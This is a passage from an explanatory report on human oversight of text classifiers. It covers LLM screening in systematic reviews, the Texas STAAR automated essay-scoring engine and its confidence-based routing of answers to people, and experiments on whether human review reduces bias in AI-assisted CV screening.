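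Other estimates of single readers' recall vary widely. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* found three earlier studies, some with student reviewers, in which it ranged from 47% to 90%. Pairs of readers missed an estimated 1% of the relevant texts at most.

Researchers often cite Wang and colleagues to show that people make mistakes. Their study found an error rate of 10.76% across 25 reviews and 139,467 records, counting both studies wrongly excluded and studies wrongly kept. Only 5.48% of the records ended up in the final reviews. Two readers judged each record, and if both rejected a study, nobody could count the error. At most one of the two decisions on each included study can therefore be counted as a wrong exclusion, which is at most about 2.7% of all decisions. At least roughly three quarters of the counted errors must then be studies that a reader kept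 and the team later dropped. Keeping them was often sensible because the abstract didn't say enough to rule them out.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with error rates similar to people's may be good enough, for example as one of two reviewers. That depends on which errors it makes, because wrongly excluding 10% of the relevant studies may change the result of the review, while wrongly keeping 10% of the records wastes some time.

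### Language models as first or second reader

A language model can screen studies using written criteria, without first learning from labelled examples. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two roles for it. As a first screener, the model discards the studies it classifies as irrelevant and people read the rest. This saves most of the work, but any study the model discards is hard to recover. As a second screener, the model reads the same studies as a person, and the team can keep a study if either of them selects it, or only if both do.

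If a person has 87% recall, a model has 90%, and their mistakes are independent, keeping every study that either selects gives a recall of 98.7%. Keeping only the studies that both select gives 78%, which is worse than either alone. If the model misses only studies that the person also misses, the first rule gives just 90%.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports the strongest result for a model so far. It tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system's recall was 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and it correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant records, compared with their 98.1%. The reference label was the original reviewers' decision after reading the full text.

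The last part of that study raises doubts about such labels. The system repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records, and two people checked every discrepancy. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64, and in a typical review it wrongly excluded none. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, but if the original authors overlooked any, a test against their decisions would count the system as wrong for finding them. After the human checks, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it, which could change what a doctor concludes.

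Results for other models vary more. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o in a continually updated review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tried three models on five reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports how well two models performed when its team used them for screening.

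| Test | Model | Reference label | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | GPT-4o | Included after full-text reading | 100% |
| Anhedonia | GPT-4o | Kept by people at the abstract stage | 58 to 100% |
| Five reviews | Llama 3.1 | Human reviewers' decisions | 90 to 100% |
| Five reviews | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human reviewers' decisions | 90 to 100% |
| Five reviews | Qwen 2.5 | Human reviewers' decisions | 77 to 89% |
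| Emergency departments | Llama 3.3 | People's labels on a sample | 67.5% |
| Emergency departments | Llama 4 Scout | People's labels on a sample | 80% |

The first two rows describe the same model on the same review. Judged against people's first impressions, the model sometimes seems to miss four in ten relevant records, but people had kept those records for a closer look and then rejected them. It missed none of the studies that the reviewers finally used. The first row matters more to a reader of the finished review.

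In the anhedonia review, the model would have reduced the reading by 65% to 85%. In the five-review study, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced abstract screening by 62% to 97%. But those reviews had only 20 to 70 eligible studies each, so a recall of 90% would miss two studies in the smallest one. The emergency department team concluded that neither of its models should exclude studies alone, and had people settle disagreements and low-confidence cases. All these models are older and weaker than the best ones available now, so the low recall figures are a poor guide to what a team could achieve today. They do show that a team can't assume one model will have good recall because another did.

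Some published figures also come from samples with a much higher share of relevant records than a real search. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on records from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, half of them relevant, the best recall was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person, and the best precision was about 93% for a model and 91% for a person. A model that finds every relevant record and wrongly keeps 8% of irrelevant ones would have a precision of 93% on such a set. In a search where one record in 100 is relevant, its precision would be 11%, so most of the records it kept would be irrelevant. It would still be useful, because people could skip about 91% of the abstracts.

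Agreement between the model and a person can mislead for the same reason. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* paired human screeners with an earlier trained classifier. They disagreed on only 8% of abstracts, which gave a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.85 (for yes-or-no labels, double the share of agreement, minus one). But the classifier kept only 2% of the abstracts, while single reviewers kept 7% and the finished reference review kept 10%. A program that rejected every abstract would have disagreed with a single reviewer about 7% of the time and scored about 0.86.

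When the person and the classifier disagreed, a second person decided between them and usually agreed with the first person. Those decisions were probably right, given how few abstracts the classifier kept.

### What Cochrane and its allies require

Cochrane, the international network best known for systematic reviews, has long preferred two independent readers. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane allows one reader for titles and abstracts if two are not feasible, but considers it essential that two people decide on the full texts.

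In 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including the tool's version, its purpose, the evidence that it works and its limitations. The four organisations suggest using AI as a second reader in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens the abstracts.

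The position builds on a set of recommendations called RAISE. New RAISE guidance on choosing and using tools, published in March 2026, distinguishes two ways of checking a tool. Under "human verification", a person reads the output and corrects it. Under "validation within the review", the team tests the tool on the review at hand and may use its output if it performs adequately, for instance at a level comparable to people. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, puts any use of AI in screening in the second category, so a good result on another team's review is not enough.

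The four bodies also require human oversight, but a person doesn't have to approve each decision. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains that reviewers meet the requirement by assessing the tool and by justifying and reporting its use. Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe an example review in which AI decides on the abstracts by itself if it performs well enough, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. People would be on the loop for those abstracts, although they would have tested the system a good deal before letting it run.

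There is no agreed standard for how well AI tools must perform. Cochrane is testing one in a project called CESAR, which compares AI tools with human-only work in roughly 15 real review updates. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, the study's protocol, allows the researchers to drop weak tools and add new ones during the study.

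For screening, they drop a tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second rule is more lenient when the sample is small. If a tool finds 45 of 50 relevant studies, its recall is 90% and the interval reaches about 97%, so they keep it. If it finds 180 of 200, recall is still 90%, but the interval ends at about 94%, so they drop it. A single human reader who misses 13% of studies would also fail the second rule, given enough studies. That standard seems reasonable for a tool that replaces a pair of readers, but harsh for one that only assists a person who would otherwise work alone.

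### Errors that everyone shares

Reviewers and lawyers have advantages that few other overseers of classifiers have. They know the subject and can spend minutes on a difficult text. The ranking sets their reading order but does not propose labels, so it probably anchors them less than the advice in the laboratory experiments anchored participants. They can also estimate recall before anybody relies on the result, and a medical team can add a missed study in the next update.

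None of this helps much when the classifier and the human reader make the same mistake. Suppose a trial measured the side effect that a review is about, but its abstract doesn't mention it. The classifier ranks the trial low, and a reader who finds the abstract in the sample of discarded documents also rejects it, so the estimated recall remains high. Reading the full text of some of the sampled records would reveal the problem, but it costs about eight times as much per record.

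Unclear criteria cause a different problem. If a review covers "young people" and nobody has decided whether a 19-year-old counts, two careful readers will label the same trials differently and the classifier will learn a mixture of the two rules. If the team settles the question halfway through, it has to correct the earlier labels too, or the ranking will still reflect both rules. Recall also covers only the collection the team searched, so it does not account for a trial that the database search missed or an email that an employee deleted.

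In a lawsuit, the side searching for documents may also prefer not to find some of them. Its lawyers can interpret "relevant" narrowly, and a classifier trained on their labels will rank documents by that narrow definition. If the same lawyers label the sample used to measure recall, recall will look good because it is measured against the same definition. The other side sees only the documents it is given, so it has good reason to ask who labels the sample as well as how large it is.

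## Texas exam essays: sending the uncertain answers to people

Texas uses a classifier to decide which exam answers people need to read. Since December 2023, a program called the automated scoring engine has scored the written answers in the English-language version of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state's school tests. About a quarter of the answers also go to human scorers, whose score replaces the engine's. For the rest, the engine's score is final unless somebody asks for a rescore.

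The change followed a law that, starting in the 2022–23 school year, limits multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and the state had 21 days to report the results. The state's education agency estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, with the engine, the agency needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000.

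The most detailed figures come from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests. The tests had 16 short questions, worth one or two points each, and eight essays, worth up to six points for ideas and up to four for spelling, grammar and punctuation. Students wrote 9.69 million answers, and people scored 28.2% of them.

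### How an answer reaches a person

The engine first learns from answers that students gave when the state tried out the questions in 2022 or 2023, together with the scores people gave them. During the real test, people score a random sample of the new answers. Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, retrains it on part of that sample and then rescores everything. The rules for each answer run in this order:

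1. The engine gives zero to answers that are blank, refuse the task ("I don't know"), are mostly in Spanish or mostly repeat the same text. It does the same to essays of fewer than nine words and essays that mostly copy the passage. Nobody reads these answers.
2. A random 10% of the remaining answers go to people, as a check on the engine and as material for retraining.
3. Unusual answers go to expert scorers. These include answers full of words the engine did not meet in training, and essays on which its two internal models differ by more than a point.
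4. Answers with a confidence score in the lowest 10% for that question go to people.

In practice the last rule sent about 16% of answers to people, because the original and the retrained engine each flagged its own lowest tenth. The scorers do not see the engine's score, so it can't anchor them as the AI's label could in the hotel review experiment. Two people read each essay sent for human scoring, and the agency adds their scores. If the two scores differ by more than a point, an expert decides.

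About 10% of all essays, or some 320,000, received automatic zeros, as did almost 16% of third-grade essays. The random check doesn't seem to cover these zeros, since it included 9% of all essays, which is a tenth of those left after the zeros. If it doesn't, nobody reviews the zero given to a student who answers the English test mostly in Spanish, although people score every written answer on the Spanish version, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

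### Choosing two thresholds

Platforms route social media posts in a similar way. The general method is simplest for a yes-or-no decision. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a rule with two thresholds. The system accepts a case if the classifier's probability of "yes" is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the probability is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person.

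The method assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the texts given a 90% chance of being "yes" are in fact "yes". Engineers check this by grouping texts by predicted probability and counting how many in each group are "yes". If a calibrated classifier gives "yes" a probability of p, the chance that its decision is wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 10% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. To get the most correct decisions from a fixed number of reviews, people should therefore read the cases nearest 0.5 first.

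Muric and Minton set the thresholds by the number of reviews an organisation can afford. In their simulations of 10,000 cases, the first reviews brought the largest gains and later ones brought less and less. They mention costs as an alternative. If a reviewer never errs, the calculation is short:

upper threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong acceptance)

lower threshold = cost of a review / cost of a wrong rejection

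If a review costs $2, a wrong acceptance $40 and a wrong rejection $10, the thresholds are 0.95 for accepting a case and 0.20 for rejecting one. Accepting a case requires more certainty than rejecting one because a wrong acceptance costs more.

Muric and Minton acknowledge that real reviewers make mistakes, but leave this out of their model. If a reviewer is right 88% of the time, sending them a case that the classifier has a 95% chance of getting right makes an error more likely. Even if reviews were free, that reviewer should see only cases where the classifier's chance of being right is below 88%.

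An essay has more than two possible scores, so the uncertain answers lie around several boundaries instead of one. The agency's 2023 document says that low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. To find them, a second model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score, and the agency ranks the answers by that estimate. The estimates don't have to be fully calibrated for ranking, because if every one were ten points too high, the same answers would still be in the lowest tenth.

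But ranking answers by confidence also means that people score a tenth of the answers to every question, even when the engine scores that question well. On one ninth-grade question, the engine agreed with human scorers on 95.1% of the "low-confidence" answers, while two human scorers agreed with each other on 94.6%. People scored about 75,000 of these answers with no visible benefit.

### When routing improves the scores

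Suppose an engine scores 100,000 answers. It is 95% accurate on the 75,000 answers with the highest confidence and 70% accurate on the other 25,000. People are 88% accurate on those harder answers.

| | Answers | Right, engine alone | Right, with routing | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, engine decides | 75,000 | 71,250 | 71,250 | 3,750 |
| Low confidence, people decide | 25,000 | 17,500 | 22,000 | 3,000 |
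| Total | 100,000 | 88,750 | 93,250 | 6,750 |

Routing raises accuracy from 88.75% to 93.25%. Of the 6,750 remaining errors, 3,750 are in answers that nobody reads, so more accurate scorers could not remove them. If people were also only 70% accurate on the hard answers, routing would not improve accuracy, and the state would still have to pay the scorers.

Routing therefore works only if the engine's confidence score is lower where it makes more mistakes, and if people do better than the engine on the answers they receive. When both hold, the gain can be large. *More Applicable Text Classification with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen, 2024) reports a test of a tool for moderating comments on news sites, in which sending 25% of the comments to people raised classification performance from 78% to 96%.

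### Are people better at the hard answers?

For short answers in Texas, the agreement figures suggest that they are.

| Short answers, spring 2024 | Engine and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low-confidence answers | 72.5% | 78.9% |

In the random sample, the engine matched the human score more often than a second person did. On the low-confidence answers it matched less often, which is the pattern needed to justify sending those answers to people. The first row slightly overstates the engine's agreement with the human score, because about a quarter of the random sample was also used to retrain it.

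Agreement rates can be used to estimate accuracy. Two people who are each right 88% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree 78.9% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), which matches the figure for low-confidence answers. An engine that agrees with such a person 72.5% of the time is right about 80% of the time. People would then be about 8 points more accurate than the engine, instead of the 18 in the worked example. This estimate is rough because half of the questions had three possible scores and scorers may make the same mistakes.

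The case is weaker for essays. In the random sample, the engine gave the same score for ideas as people did on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and was at least two points off on 7% to 13%. Its quadratic weighted kappa was still between 0.86 and 0.92, well above the 0.70 the agency requires. This measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones.

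Two human readers also often disagreed on low-confidence essays, giving the same score only 48% to 63% of the time. On 11 of the 16 scores (two for each of the eight essays), at least one of the engine's two models matched a human reader more often than the two readers matched each other. It is therefore doubtful that a single reader would improve on the engine for many of these essays. Texas uses two readers and adds their scores, which should even out some of their individual mistakes.

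Ordinary routing is based on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, but a text that confuses the classifier may confuse people too. A method called learning to defer tries to deal with this problem directly. Muric and Minton trace it to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained a classifier together with a rule for handing cases to people. Such a rule can use people's past decisions to identify the cases they handle better than the classifier does. It might send a scorer an essay with an unusual but clear argument, and leave the classifier to score one on which any two scorers would disagree. Later work extends the method to choose the best of several experts for each case. The best combination of classifier and rule can be very hard to compute. The method also requires human decisions on many of the texts the classifier judges, but Texas already collects suitable data, because people score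 a random sample of the essays the engine has scored.

### Does confidence work equally well for every group?

The agency compared the engine's scores with people's for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students and those still learning English, and found very similar results across the groups. On two-point questions, the engine agreed with people on 78.1% to 78.8% of answers in every group. The gap between its average score and people's stayed within the agency's limit of 0.15 standard deviations in every group. For boys and English learners, the engine fell short of the standard for exact agreement on one two-point question in tenth grade.

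These checks show how well the engine scores each group overall, but not whether its confidence score picks out its mistakes equally well in each group, and the agency's report has no figures on that. Suppose the worked example had 10,000 answers by English learners, and the engine was right on 88.75% of them, as it is for everybody, but its confidence was unrelated to its errors. It would keep 7,500 answers and get about 844 of them wrong, compared with 375 for the same number of typical answers. If people were again right on 88% of the other 2,500, the group would end up with 1,144 errors instead of 675, because routing would correct far fewer of the engine's mistakes.

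The random sample could settle this, because the agency has the engine's score and confidence, and a human score, for each answer in it. The agency could compare how often the two scores agree at each confidence level in each group, and report how many high-confidence mistakes the engine makes in each.

### What the rescores do and don't prove

School leaders' first complaint was about zeros. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of the district's students, depending on the grade, were getting zeros. The statewide random sample suggests that the engine is not unusually harsh. In all eight grades, people gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did. In fifth grade, people gave it to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. This comparison leaves out the automatic zeros, which no person scored. Under the state's scoring guide, even a genuine attempt can earn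 zero.

Districts then began paying to have people rescore tests. A parent or district can request a rescore for $50, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. The score can go up but not down. The results below come from the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), published before the statewide count was complete.

| Tests | Sent for rescoring | Share that went up |
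|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | About 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025 | About 21,600 | 28% |

Districts choose tests that look wrong, such as a zero for a strong writer, so the results don't show that the engine misjudges a third of all essays. The agency also says that some of the original scores came from people, and second readings often differ from first ones. In the 2024 random sample, people and the engine gave different scores for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays, though their average scores were almost the same. If about half of those differences were in the student's favour, rescoring essays picked at random would raise 20% to 25% of the ideas scores, which is not much lower than the statewide 28%.

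The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. In Dallas, nearly 40% of the scores rose by at least four points out of ten, and scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted statewide. Automatic zeros, which were more common in third grade than in any other grade in 2024, may be one cause. An eight-word essay is unlikely to gain four points on a second reading, but one that quotes the passage at length might. The agency could test this by having people score a random sample of the zeros.

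In August 2024, five districts sued to stop the state from using the results in its A-to-F school ratings, and 28 more later joined them. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but the appeals court dismissed the claims in July 2025. The state's experts had defended the engine over 160 pages of testimony, and the districts had called no expert. Harvard professor Andrew Ho testified for the state that the engine does better than a second human reader would. The 2024 figures support this for short answers as a whole, but not for low-confidence answers.

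The court gave little weight to the rescores, reasoning that they show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is fair, but it applies equally to the agency's evidence, which also consists of agreement with human scorers. The agency did use a random sample, which is much better than a set of appeals for estimating how the engine does on average. Appeals are better at revealing a group of mistakes that the sample misses, as may have happened in third grade.

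At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores of 22 of 59 tests, and seven students passed an English test they had failed. The principal doubted that the school's parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on an appeal. Dallas took that risk for them, and at $50 for each unchanged score, its 2025 requests would have cost about $176,000. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 proposed free human rescoring, at a parent's request, for students who fail a machine-scored test. Human scorers would then spend their time on the answers where a mistake does the most harm, which a confidence score does not measure.

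Schools can gain from rescoring as well. Arlington submitted 4,370 requests in 2025, according to the Star-Telegram. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 of its campuses received higher scores that December and some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter.

Texas was still using the engine in September 2026, with people reviewing at least a quarter of the scores. That month the state raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but the engine had not scored any of the answers involved, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). These answers were a word, a number or a short phrase, and experts decided to accept some that did not fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". Districts can now also look for scoring mistakes in longer answers more easily because, under the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment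 Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025), they can download the written answers of a whole school or district, starting with the spring 2026 tests.

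## CV screening: does human review reduce discrimination?

Most employers that use AI to sort CVs keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. One reason for human review is to stop the program from discriminating, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly for that purpose.

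The evidence that human review reduces discrimination in CV screening is mixed. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people chose white and non-white applicants about equally until a biased program advised them, and then they largely copied its bias. In a European Commission experiment, professionals followed AI advice only weakly, but a discriminatory program still biased their choices against women. At a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI's list would have given them.

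### The demographic parity ratio and the 80% rule

A common measure of unequal treatment divides one group's selection rate by another's:

demographic parity ratio = share of women selected / share of men selected

If an employer interviews 70 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 7% divided by 10%, or 0.70. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the 80% rule in US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers point out in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) that this is a rule of thumb from American practice and may not suit Europe.

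The ratio is unreliable for small numbers. If an employer interviews five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8, but interviewing one fewer woman would lower it to 0.6. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which a similar ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the employer chose well, since picking applicants at random would give a ratio of about 1.

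When selection happens in stages, the overall ratio of women's to men's selection rates is the product of the ratios at each stage. Suppose a classifier passes 350 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.70. If a reviewer then invites one in five from each group, 70 women and 100 men get interviews, so the ratio is still 0.70. To make it 1, the reviewer would have to invite 29% of the women who passed and 20% of the men. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist and treats both groups equally therefore leaves the classifier's bias unchanged. Removing it requires either a deliberate preference for the disadvantaged group or access to the applicants the classifier rejected.

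### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good CVs. Names and club memberships indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and was included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

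Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers made up the recommendations, as Cabrera and colleagues did for the hotel reviews. The neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and no others. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking CVs. They also tested an equally strong bias towards non-white candidates.

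The researchers counted only trials in which participants avoided the unqualified candidate. Three of the four qualified men therefore got an interview, and one racial group got two of the three places. The table shows how often the white men got two places. The last column converts the figures for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, into a parity ratio.

| AI's recommendations | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs | Non-white to white selection rate, high-status jobs |
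|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% | 1.01 |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% | 1.02 |
| Moderately favour white men | 75% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Severely favour white men | 90% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favour non-white men | 25% | 23% | 1.40 |
| Severely favour non-white men | 9% | 14% | 1.74 |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its rate of preference, which was about 74% for white men in high-status jobs. They slightly resisted severe bias. The 90% figure is the share of trials in which the AI's favoured group got the majority of the places, not the share of individual recommendations that people accepted. The design also limits how unequal the result can be. Someone who always followed the severely biased AI would still interview both white men and one of the two other candidates, a ratio of 0.5.

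Participants with a low opinion of the AI's advice could still be swayed by it. Among those who rated the advice as poor, severe bias in favour of non-white men lowered the chance of a white majority in high-status jobs by 45 points. Among those who called the advice unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognised only the bias that matched stereotypes.

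Several features of the experiment made copying more likely. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had no merit-based reason to reject the advice and could reasonably use it to break a tie. They also saw each level of bias only once, too rarely to tell bias from coincidence. Many participants were also in a hurry or careless, and chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the 2,300 trials. The researchers discarded these trials, and another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each candidate.

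The finding that people chose equally without AI is also less firm than the other findings. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, white men got the majority in 41% of trials without AI. This leans toward the stereotype, although it did not differ significantly from the result with neutral advice. The trial without AI always came first, when participants were freshest.

### Can bias training help?

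The experiment also tested whether taking an implicit association test could reduce bias. Some participants took the test before they read the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. It measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status, and employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first, but the paper supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs. This overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The 13% describes a trend in which participants more often chose a majority of Black candidates for high-status jobs. The figure for Hispanic candidates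 was similar. For Asian candidates, the change was that participants preferred them less for low-status jobs.

Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions. If the test helps, it may be by reminding people of stereotypes just before they choose, in which case a short reminder might work as well. Participants took the test in the same session as they made their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether annual training would affect decisions made months later.

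### A fair program and a discriminatory one

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants saw a table with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score rather than CV text. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people treat a program's advice, not about how well classifiers read CVs.

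The applicants were real people who had taken part in tests earlier in 2023, when 528 Italians and Germans added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of program. "Generic" programs predicted performance from all six characteristics, while "fair" programs did not receive gender or nationality. The generic hiring program was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, although the researchers warn that these figures may be too high because the programs were not tested on separate data.

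Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. Those in human resources decided whom to hire for the adding task, and those in banking decided whom to lend to. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third decided alone, a third had the fair program and a third had the generic one. The programs graded every characteristic from "- -" to "+ +" and gave each applicant an overall grade.

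The researchers told participants that the generic program took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. An applicant's table could show "Male + +" beside "Female - -". Yet participants followed this program about as readily as the fair one. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the two groups also rated their programs as about equally fair.

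Participants did not follow either program very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the program, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. Because participants relied so little on either program, the experiment was unlikely to find a large difference between the two programs.

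Even weak advice changed whom participants selected. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. In the full report's regression, a woman had about a 54% chance of being selected over an otherwise similar man, which gives men a parity ratio of 0.85. This preference disappeared when participants used the fair program. When they used the generic program, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic program also favoured Germans, and participants who used it discriminated against Italians.

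The fair program did not remove bias by nationality. Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians and German professionals Germans, and they could act on that preference whatever the program advised. Beforehand, only 17% of participants had rated gender as irrelevant, and only 10% nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they used either program or no program, so the AI's influence seems to have added to these preferences instead of replacing them.

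This makes it hard to say whether people corrected the discriminatory program. They ignored much of its advice, which must have limited the effect of its bias, but they ignored the fair program's advice just as often, which must have limited the effect of its fairness too.

Incentives also matter here, because participants earned more by picking applicants who would perform well, and the generic program was the more accurate of the two. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring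 the results of their AI-assisted decisions.

### What recruiters did at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers used the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 23 on average. Since 2023, an AI program has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts between April 2023 and July 2025.

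Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in its search results. To measure gender balance, the researchers used the gender that candidates had reported before September 2021, when the portal stopped asking, and inferred the gender of the rest from first names. The pattern was the same when they used only self-reported gender.

For each month, the researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, using all available CVs as the pool, and then averaged the monthly ratios. For the AI alone, they supposed that Jobindex had automatically contacted the top-ranked candidates for each vacancy, matching the number the recruiter actually contacted.

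| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Top of the AI's list, where recruiters used it | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list, including their own searches | 0.854 |
| Contacted from those recruiters' own searches only | 0.876 |

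The AI's list fails the 80% rule, but the recruiters' final choices pass it whether or not they used the list. Recruiters who used the list had the highest ratio, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together do better than either alone.

The strongest support for human involvement comes from comparing the AI and the recruiters on the same vacancies. Where recruiters used the AI's list, contacting its top names would have given a ratio of 0.710, while the people they actually contacted had a ratio of 0.854. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, recruiters would have contacted about 85 women for every 100 men, instead of 71.

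The evidence that using the list made recruiters fairer is much weaker. They decided for themselves when to use it, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. Recruiters who used it reached 0.854 and those who skipped it 0.813, a difference of 0.041. (The text of the paper gives 0.063, which is the difference for their own later searches only, so it is unclear which gap its significance test refers to.)

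Differences between the vacancies seem to account for much of that difference. The AI's top list had a ratio of 0.699 over all vacancies and 0.710 over those where recruiters used it. If the averages combine roughly in proportion to the number of vacancies, the ratio was about 0.68 for vacancies where recruiters did not use the list. The AI produced its list the same way for both groups, so the gap of about 0.03 between them probably reflects the kind of job. That would leave only about 0.01 for any benefit from seeing the list.

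The high ratio for later searches may also have a simple cause. Suppose 20 men and 20 women suit a job, and the recruiter picks eight men and four women from the AI's list. Twelve men and sixteen women remain, so the next search will find more women even if the recruiter's method hasn't changed. By a rough calculation from the ratios in the table, only about a quarter of the contacts came from the list, so the combined result mostly reflects recruiters' own searches.

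An average can also hide large differences between occupations. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio separately for the CVs in each of 87 job categories. Women had the higher contact rate in 13 of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, but 1.39 for top management and 3.19 for hairdressing and personal care. A portal could pass the 80% rule overall while recruiters still contacted women electricians far less often than men in the same trade.

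None of these ratios proves discrimination by itself, because the researchers did not compare men and women with the same qualifications. If fewer of the women in a category have the certificate a job requires, a fair recruiter will contact fewer of them. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired. Vacancies with a more even mix of men and women had no lower share of positive replies from candidates, so balance did not seem to make the matches less suitable.

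### Why the results differ

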